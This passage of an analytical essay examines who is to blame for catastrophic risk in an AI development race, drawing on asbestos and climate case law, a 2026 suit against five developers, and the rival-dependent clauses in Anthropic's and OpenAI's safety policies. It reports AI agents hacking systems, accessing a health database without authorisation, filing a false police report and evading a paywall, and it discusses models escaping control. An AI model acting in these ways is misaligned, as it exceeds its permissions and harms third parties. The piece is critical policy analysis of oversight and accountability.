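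Both versions depend on the pills being alike, because then a company that sold twice as much DES created about twice the danger. AI systems differ too much for that, so market share would be as poor a guide to a developer's contribution to the risk as computing power is. A court would need a measure of risk that isn't based on sales.

### Asbestos and adding to a risk

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, heard claims over three workers who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. More than one employer had negligently exposed each worker to asbestos dust. Breathing more dust makes the disease more likely, but doctors couldn't tell which employer's dust had started it. The Court of Appeal had therefore rejected the claims.

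The Lords held that a claimant need only show that an employer's negligence had materially increased the risk of disease. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might have to pay for a disease it hadn't caused, but thought it a greater injustice to leave the victims with nothing. Lord Hoffmann added that an employer's duty to protect its workers from asbestos would be empty if it disappeared whenever a worker had more than one careless employer.

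In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the steel company Corus asked the House of Lords to divide the damages, which nobody had asked for in *Fairchild*. Vernon Barker had died of mesothelioma after breathing asbestos while working at a company that later became insolvent, at one Corus was responsible for, and for himself. The Lords decided by four to one that an employer liable for adding to a risk should pay in proportion to the risk it added. A judge could estimate this from the length and intensity of each exposure and the type of asbestos.

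This applies the apportionment view to money. Suppose a worker spends ten years with employer A, six with B and four with C, breathing equally dusty air throughout. The employers' shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. If B has gone bankrupt, the worker's family loses 30% of the compensation, as in the first row of the table. Lord Rodger's dissent raised this danger, which was serious because so many firms that had used asbestos no longer existed.

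Parliament reversed *Barker* for mesothelioma within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, each responsible employer owes the victim the whole sum and can recover part of it from the others, usually according to the length of exposure. Parliament could accept that C had added less risk than A and still decide that A and C, rather than the dying worker, should bear the cost of B's bankruptcy.

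The *Barker* rule still applies to other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal used it in the case of a man who died of lung cancer after ten employers exposed him to asbestos. His family sued six of them, which together accounted for 35.2% of his exposure, and recovered only that percentage of the damages. The compensation for a worker's illness can therefore depend on which cancer the asbestos caused, even if the employers behaved identically, which would be hard to explain if the payments were meant to measure blame.

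The risk from asbestos is relatively easy to divide among employers, because each employer's dust adds to it separately. Developers whose accidents are independent, as in Race 1, are in a similar position. In Race 3, some of the danger comes from the developers' effects on one another, and a judge would have no measure like years of exposure for dividing it.

Adding to someone's risk does not by itself give that person a claim, either. In 2007 the House of Lords heard claims from workers with pleural plaques, small scars on the lining of the lungs that show exposure to asbestos but usually cause no symptoms. The workers were anxious because they now knew they might develop a fatal disease. The judges refused them compensation because neither the anxiety nor the risk of a future illness counted as an injury. So under *Barker*, risk determined how much each employer owed, but a worker could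 claim only after developing a disease.

### Climate change

Climate change is the closest match to an AI race in scale. Almost everyone contributes to the danger, and no single company or country could remove it. Courts have heard cases about whether one emitter must cut its emissions and whether it must pay for climate damage or protection against it.

In *Urgenda*, the leading case of the first kind, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ordered the Dutch government in December 2019 to cut the country's greenhouse-gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had argued that its share of the world's emissions was too small for a cut to make much difference, which is often called the "drop in the ocean" defence. The court held that each country is responsible for its own part, because otherwise any country could escape responsibility by pointing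 to the others or to its own small share. It also reasoned that no reduction is negligible, since the world can emit only a limited amount more before warming becomes dangerous.

The first reason applies quite well to an AI race, but the second applies only to some races. Each tonne of carbon dioxide not emitted means a tonne less in the air, so every cut helps a little. In Race 2, however, one developer can withdraw without changing the danger.

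A later Dutch decision gave more weight to the claim that someone else would do the same. The environmental group Milieudefensie wanted Shell to cut its emissions, including those from the fuels it sells, by 45% by 2030. In November 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but it refused to order the cut. One reason was that Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuel. Other companies would then take over that trade, and Milieudefensie hadn't shown that total emissions would fall. Milieudefensie appealed in 2025.

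The two decisions are compatible. Being small didn't excuse the Netherlands, but a court may still refuse a particular order if good evidence shows that somebody else would undo its effect. A developer using the replacement defence in court would need the same kind of evidence about its own rivals.

*Lliuya v RWE* is the leading case on claims for money. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in the city of Huaraz, below a lake that has grown as a glacier melts. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, asking it to pay part of the cost of protecting his home from a flood, rather than compensation for past damage. The part he asked for equaled RWE's share of the world's industrial greenhouse-gas emissions. He first put that share at 0.47%, which came to about €17,000, and later lowered it to 0.38%.

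The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim in May 2025 because expert evidence indicated only about a 1% chance that a flood would reach the house within 30 years, and the water would be too shallow and slow to threaten the building. But the judges held that a large emitter could in principle have to pay for protection in proportion to its share of emissions, even though many others had contributed and the danger was on another continent.

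So the claim failed because the danger to one house was too small, not because there were too many emitters. The ruling partly helps anyone who wants to sue over an AI race, because the court was willing to consider a joint risk before any harm had happened, which the British judges had refused to do for the workers with pleural plaques. But it also required a real threat to the claimant's own property. A 1% chance of human extinction is far worse than a 1% chance of some water around a house, and a judge who treated 1% as too low in both cases would be making a serious mistake.

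Lliuya used emissions as a stand-in for harm. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, try to measure the harm itself. They run a simple climate model with all past emissions, then again without one company's emissions. They translate the difference in global temperature into differences in extreme heat in each region, and use past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income. They estimate that Chevron's emissions caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from 1991 to 2020.

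This is Chevron's last-in contribution, in the terms used for the four races. That measure gave absurd results in Race 2, but it suits the climate better. Warming rises roughly in line with total emissions, so the temperature is about the same whether the model removes Chevron's emissions first or last. The economic damage is less straightforward, and the highest estimate for Chevron is more than four times the lowest.

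Callahan and Mankin also remove Chevron's emissions while assuming that nobody else would have sold more oil. Their figure therefore measures the damage done by the emissions linked to Chevron, not how much better off the world would be if Chevron had never existed. This is defensible if the claim is about what a company's own products did. It would leave out a lot in an AI race, where much of a developer's effect comes from how its rivals respond. Climate scientists can also run a physical model with and without a company's emissions, but nobody has a trustworthy model of the AI industry.

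### The suit against five developers

The four organisations that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November 2026 are seeking court orders rather than damages, so they don't need such a model. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two orders they want from the San Francisco Superior Court. One would stop all the defendants from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their best on the filing date. The other would stop them from letting AI systems carry out or direct research into more capable ones.

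The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
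- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their makers may lose control of

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. They rely on possible future harm as well as past incidents, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

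Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs complain of having to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. They make this complaint because a private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court decided that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to counter an unfair practice. The law doesn't allow private plaintiffs to claim damages, so the judge will not have to divide damages among the defendants.

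An order against all five companies would also weaken the replacement defence, since none of the five could say that another of them would build the same system. But it wouldn't stop developers in China or elsewhere. If they are only a few months behind and take less care, the order could put a more dangerous developer in the lead. If they depend heavily on copying American work, it could slow them too. A judge would need evidence about these effects, as the Dutch court did with Shell.

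The plaintiffs sued the companies together, but they must still show what each one did wrong. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs open with four incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face: an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. All of these involved agents from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three companies may reasonably reply that the court shouldn't stop their work because of their competitors' accidents. The plaintiffs' best answer is that all five companies are pursuing similar systems that nobody knows how to control reliably.

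Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence of danger substantial but thinks the case for the court order the plaintiffs want is much harder to make. Hetzscholdt objects that the plaintiffs treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. Nobody can perfectly predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and governments allow them because people can test, monitor and limit the risks. The order would also be hard to apply, because new models often do better on some tests and worse on others, and the judge would have to decide what counts as "more capable".

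No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny, and Dino (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*, reported no ruling four days later. Meta declined to comment and the others didn't immediately respond. (A separate suit accuses several developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.)

OpenAI's response to another case suggests one argument the companies may use. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked the judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. He also said OpenAI wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That is a fair objection to Florida's request, since OpenAI's rivals could carry on, but a much weaker one to a suit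 that names five developers. OpenAI could still argue that legislators, not judges, should make such policies.

### Liability before and after a catastrophe

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This rule fits the attack on Hugging Face well, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone at OpenAI intending it. It fits the pressure that developers put on one another much less well. If developer A's haste leads developer B to cut its tests and B's model then escapes, a victim would naturally sue B, because B's model took the unintended action.

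Liability rules work partly by deterrence, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. But no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company expects to pay at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so it has only a fiftieth of the incentive it should have. Joint and several liability wouldn't close the gap, because the other developers couldn't cover the remaining $49 trillion either.

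Insurance wouldn't cover the shortfall. The plaintiffs in the California suit point to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer no reason to guard against extinction. State developers would also be hard to sue abroad, because governments are often immune from suits in foreign courts.

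The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests a way around part of this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, Weil would let the court add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the much larger disaster that the developer risked. If an accident did $10 million of damage, and the conduct that led to it also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe, the punitive damages would be $5 billion. The developer would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe that could leave no one to compensate.

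American courts would probably resist a payment of that size. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, which in this example would limit them to less than $100 million. Judges would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened and decide how much of that chance came from this developer. If rivals' haste accounted for half of it, a court would need a rule like joint and several liability to charge the developer for the whole risk. Charging it for only half would require proof of its share, and nobody yet knows how to prove that.

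Even a perfectly calculated payment wouldn't measure how much blame a developer deserves. A sober driver who has an accident can owe more than a drunk driver who gets home safely. Judges and legislators also choose liability rules for reasons that have little to do with how badly anyone behaved, such as who can afford insurance and which companies still exist. To decide how much a developer is to blame, a judge has to look at the developer's own choices, including whether it kept to its safety rules when its rivals moved ahead.

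## Judging safety rules that depend on what rivals do

At least two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. Each policy describes the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous, and includes provisions for when competitors take fewer precautions. Anyone who wants to hold these companies to their commitments has to know when those commitments stop applying.

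### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic has since explained that this applied whether or not other developers did the same, so the company would have had to stop if its safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4, which followed in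 July, gives the same reasons.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. In an appendix, it makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do. Two concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that help double the speed of AI progress.

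| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can |
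| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | None, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing | No |

The last row, which is not in the appendix, describes the kind of race that people worry about most. One careless competitor with a comparable model is enough to cancel the promise to match the others.

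Anthropic may already have reached the point at which these promises were meant to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold for highly capable models, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. But Amodei wrote later that month that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic would therefore struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. After the security failures of 2026, it would also struggle to show that every competitor has contained the danger. So it probably isn't bound to delay now.

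The threshold is hard to apply. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, when the threshold is 2. Anthropic has also revised the definition twice since February. When the call is this close, the company has a lot of room to decide whether its promise applies.

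OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls a capability High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it could open a new route to such harm. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

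If another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

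OpenAI keeps its rule until a rival has actually behaved badly, whereas Anthropic dropped its commitment because it expected a rival to do so. But OpenAI also considers the risk from rivals' models when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for a particular release, and the three conditions don't apply to that decision. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a release without any formal change to the rules.

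### The risk a model adds

Both companies use the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a world that already contains other developers' models. This is the last-in contribution of a single model rather than that of a whole company.

Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must assess the absolute risk from its models, meaning all the danger that remains after its safeguards. It has to analyse marginal risk only if Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk and relies partly on its rivals' models to justify going ahead. The company must then:

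- compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment
- describe any benefits of continuing
- list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

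Marginal risk is a sensible standard when one unprotected model is enough to cause the harm. Suppose the chance that terrorists will use developer A's model to make a biological weapon is 4% without safeguards and 1% with them. Developer B then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. The terrorists can use B's model instead, so the risk is about 4% whatever A does. A's safeguards then protect almost nobody, though they still hinder honest biologists.

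The same reasoning fails for models that might escape human control, because B's escaped agents wouldn't make A's any safer. Suppose each developer's model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards and a 1% chance with them, and the accidents are independent. If B has no safeguards, the total risk is about 5% if A keeps its own and nearly 8% if A drops them. A's safeguards therefore reduce the total risk by almost as much as they did before B's release. OpenAI applies the same rule to all three kinds of ability, although it suits biological weapons much better than AI self-improvement.

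### Whether a pause by one developer is pointless

Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 was mainly about pausing, and many people in the industry share its concern. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American developers and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. A report summarised by Fudan University concluded that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint pause, because its competitors would carry on and it would fall behind.

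This worry is reasonable for a long pause but weaker for a short one, and Anthropic has since held back alone. Amodei said in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of building a model) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that it had also paused the general release of new models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough yet. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in this race, but it hasn't forced Anthropic out.

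So the argument about falling behind could have justified a narrower change. Anthropic could have kept its commitment to stop when its safeguards weren't ready, with an exception for pauses long enough for a less careful rival to take the lead. Instead it gave up the general commitment. In April, after readers pointed out unclear wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Every company has that freedom, and it gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

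Defenders of version 3.0 can reply that Anthropic added other ways to hold it accountable. The risk reports are new, and if a report covers highly capable models and omits information a safety researcher would need, an outside reviewer must see the full text and publish a commentary. Anthropic also sets public safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, though it says they are not hard commitments. The added information about danger is useful, but it does not replace a promise to stop.

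In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects more generally to relative standards because a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. A marginal-risk analysis can show at most that a company adds little to the danger, which is a very low bar if every developer is careless.

Such an analysis can also leave out how a company affects its rivals' behavior. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that when Anthropic races to lead on safety, it induces others to race too. Anthropic's list of what to include in a marginal-risk analysis omits this effect. In Race 3, the race with competitive pressure, A's last-in contribution is 15 percentage points. If A assumed that B and C would be just as careless without A, it would estimate its contribution at only about 9 points.

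Anthropic's own definition encourages this mistake by describing marginal-risk analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Some of those risks may be unavoidable for Anthropic, but others may exist partly because of Anthropic. The developers could avoid nearly all of these risks if they acted together.

### How small steps add up

Even if every developer measured its marginal risk correctly, the total risk could keep rising. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 5%, and five developers follow a rule that no new model may add more than 1 percentage point to it. They take turns releasing models that each add exactly 1 point. The total is 10% after one round and 25% after four. Every release complies with the rule, because each developer counts all earlier releases, including its own, as part of the existing risk.

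The risk ratchets up because each release makes the next one look normal. The twentieth release raises the risk from 24% to 25%, which seems a small change in a world already in great danger, but the first release also added one percentage point. A proportional rule would be even worse. If each model could add a fifth to the existing risk, the total would pass 25% at the ninth release.

One remedy is to add up each developer's releases. After four rounds each developer has added 4 points, four times what the rule seemed to allow. OpenAI promises not to meaningfully increase the overall risk when it lowers its safeguards. Several small reductions should count together under that promise, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether they do.

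OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival prevents one kind of ratchet, because if every developer kept it, none would loosen its safeguards until another did so first. But the least careful developer would still set the minimum for the whole industry, and the minimum would drop each time that developer cut its safeguards again. Two companies could also lead each other to weaken their safeguards by mistake, if each underestimated the other's and lowered its own to just above that estimate. And because the promise is about safeguards, the risk could still rise if the companies released more models or more capable ones.

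### Choosing a baseline that does not move

The ratchet works because every release raises the baseline, the level of risk against which a developer compares its next step. Three other baselines would stop it. The table assumes that the five developers release models as before unless the rule forbids it.

| Rule for each release | Total after one round | Total after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Add no more than 1 point to the existing total | 10% | 25% |
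| Keep the total within 1 point of its level on a fixed date (5%) | 6% | 6% |
| Keep the total below or at a fixed ceiling of 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Add no more than 1 point, over all your releases, to what the total would be if everyone else complied (5%) | 10% | 10% |

OpenAI and Anthropic already use a fixed date to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI judges how much a model could help a novice make a biological weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares a model's effect with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model therefore can't look harmless just because other dangerous models already exist. But neither company uses a fixed date to limit how much a rival's behaviour can affect its precautions.

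Using a fixed date to set the limit on total risk has two drawbacks. If the risk was already too high on that date, the rule allows it. The first developer to act can also use up the whole allowance, as happens in the table, leaving none for a rival whose model might be more useful.

A fixed ceiling has the same problem with allowances and could make a race worse. If the industry is 5 points of risk below the ceiling, each developer has a reason to release its model before the others use up the room. Somebody would have to measure the total and divide the room that's left. A separate limit for each model avoids that, and OpenAI has one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says that the company doesn't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one,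 as in Häggström's example of many releases at 2% each.

The last rule in the table compares each developer's conduct with a world in which all the others take proper care. A's first model adds 1 point of risk to that world and passes. Its second would bring A's addition to 2 points, so it fails whether or not B has been reckless in the meantime. The total still reaches 10% because each of the five developers uses its allowance once, but none can use another's misconduct as an excuse.

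This is the best baseline for judging how careful a developer was, since it depends on the developer's own choices. A judge could start applying it by holding Anthropic to the standard it has already set out for every developer. The company's risk reports must discuss, where relevant, whether it meets that standard itself.

The baseline can require the wrong thing when others don't comply. In the biological weapons example, A would have to keep safeguards that no longer protect anybody. A judge should therefore accept that a particular safeguard had become useless if the developer can prove it. Whether the developer should have been in the race at all is a separate question, which depends on how its rivals would really have behaved.

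### How the clauses affect blame

Developers deserve some credit for publishing these rules, because warning people early that a commitment may not hold is much better than telling them once they are in danger. Anthropic withdrew its commitment publicly, before the situation it feared had arisen, so governments and employees who had relied on the commitment had some time to respond.

Announcing a choice in advance doesn't make it right. A driver who announces that he speeds when other people do is honest, but he is still to blame for speeding. If a developer lowers a safeguard that would have prevented an accident, a policy that allowed this shows only that the developer followed rules it wrote and can change.

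The clauses may also change how rivals behave. If developer B expects developer A to loosen its rules as soon as anyone else does, B has less reason to think high standards will last, and may loosen its own rules first. A would then share the blame for B's decision, because A could have foreseen it.

There is a plausible argument for the opposite effect. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price gives its competitors less reason to cut theirs, because doing so won't win them many customers. Similarly, if B knows that A will respond to carelessness by speeding up, B gains less by being careless. This works only if B wants to get ahead of A, would rather both were careful than both careless, and believes that A will notice. It does not restrain a developer that doesn't believe in the danger, which is the kind Anthropic and OpenAI say they are worried about.

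Promises to match greater care are more clearly useful. A developer that uses the replacement defence honestly should offer to stop if the others stop, and Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if they all have strong safety measures is a version of that offer. But if five developers all made Anthropic's promise, each could wait for strong evidence that the other four had acted, and none would ever have to act. A promise to act on the same day as the others, with inspections, would avoid this. The report that Fudan University summarises proposes a pause of that kind, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together if they could verify one another's compliance.

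Finally, the clauses are evidence of what a developer knew. Anthropic has stated in writing that the total risk depends on several developers and that the least careful could set the pace. If it ever relies on marginal risk, it will also have to state that the industry's risk is high and that it chose to go ahead, so it could not then claim ignorance. A developer that publishes nothing about its rivals leaves less evidence, but a judge shouldn't be more lenient because of that, since failing to consider an obvious danger is negligent.

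A developer that can't claim ignorance may still argue that its rivals left it no safe way to stop. The strength of that excuse depends partly on whether the developer tried to change the situation. The last item Anthropic requires in a marginal-risk analysis, an account of its efforts to encourage regulation, could therefore matter more to how much blame it bears than the comparison with its competitors.

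## Judging what a developer did to slow or end the race

A developer that can't remove a danger alone may be able to remove it with others. In Race 2, where any one of three developers is enough to create a 20% risk, A would not reduce the risk by leaving. But suppose there is a 10% chance that B and C would accept a joint halt with inspections if A proposed it. Proposing it would cut the expected risk by 2 percentage points, and A would give up almost nothing unless the others agreed. A is to blame if it never makes the proposal, even if its decision to keep racing made no difference.

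### The duty to organise

Virginia Held gave the classic argument for such a duty in her 1970 paper *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* In one example, passengers on a subway train watch one stranger attack and kill another, although together they could easily stop him. She holds them responsible because any reasonable person could see what they had to do. In another example, which is closer to AI, passers-by find a man trapped and bleeding in a collapsed building. They could save him if they worked together, but they disagree about how, and he dies. Held thinks they may be to blame for not organising themselves to choose a plan, but she doesn't blame them for failing to carry out a particular one, because no plan was obviously right.

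The philosopher Stephanie Collins developed the idea in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), arguing that unorganised strangers can't have a duty as a group, because the group can't decide to act on it. Instead, each of them has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can decide, provided that the need is serious, enough of the others might join in and the burden is reasonable. If a swimmer is in trouble off a beach, this could mean shouting that you will join a human chain and taking the hand of anyone else who offers.

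AI developers differ from people on a beach because they profit from the race and may each hope to win it. That makes organising harder. But they have also had years to do it rather than minutes, and they employ lawyers and policy staff who could draft an agreement. A judge can ask five things about what a developer did:

- did it propose terms that its rivals could accept or reject?
- did it let outsiders check its work?
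- did it accept costs before its rivals did?
- did it lobby for binding rules or against them?
- did it keep its word?

### What each company endorsed in September 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned in June 2026 that AI systems might soon design and build their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic favoured a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. OpenAI argued the same week that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both positions are reasonable, and both allowed the companies to keep developing AI in the meantime.

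In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told his staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals.

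Amodei published terms the next day. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Altman, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), though they did not all back the same thing.

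| Leader | What he endorsed | What he left open or conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slower progress, and evaluators inside Anthropic whatever others did | Speed limits, which needed agreement with rivals and government support |
| Altman | Slower progress, and the same kind of evaluators at OpenAI | How much slower, since he expected progress to remain rapid |
| Musk | The essay in general ("Dario is right") | Everything specific |
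| Hassabis | The direction of the essay | The details, which he said needed working through |

Amodei did best at proposing terms, but the only step he committed Anthropic to unconditionally was a way of checking developers, which doesn't slow any of them down. Altman went further in one respect, saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Hassabis was like Held's passers-by, who agree that somebody should save the man but disagree about how. Under Held's argument, he and the others then had a duty to settle the details.

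ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. He deserves some credit for being clear, because a developer that refuses openly lets its rivals plan for the refusal, but it still has to justify refusing.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. There seems to have been no ruling by early December.

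American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, but doesn't require any company to move as fast as it can. The subscribers therefore have to prove an agreement, and a few approving posts on one day are weak evidence of one. If they proved one, safety might be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court ruled that a group can't justify such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

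A private pact to limit speed would carry a legal risk. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, but Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Hawley's worry is sensible, since companies could use a safety pact to keep out newcomers or raise prices.

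The legal risk excuses a developer for not signing a private agreement with rivals to slow down, but for little else. A developer can delay its own models, give evaluators access and ask Congress for rules without making any agreement with a rival. Even the subscribers say they don't object to companies seeking regulation or an exemption. Developers can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though its answer wouldn't prevent private suits. OpenAI would struggle to use this excuse at all, because Altman has said the company didn't need to wait.

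### Evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their promise about evaluators fairly quickly. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access, and said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

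In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf doubts that this kind of checking can work. He objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks, because those supervisors are there by law and can call on heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators to earn far less than the employees beside them, and so to end up applying for jobs at the company. He compares them instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

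METR's work so far is a partial answer. It said publicly that Anthropic might already have crossed one of its own danger thresholds, which a captured auditor would be reluctant to publish. But Karpf is right that METR can't fine Anthropic or stop a release, and that its access depends on the company's consent. A developer that gives evaluators access deserves credit for openness, but not for giving anyone else the power to block a release.

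On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page text with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

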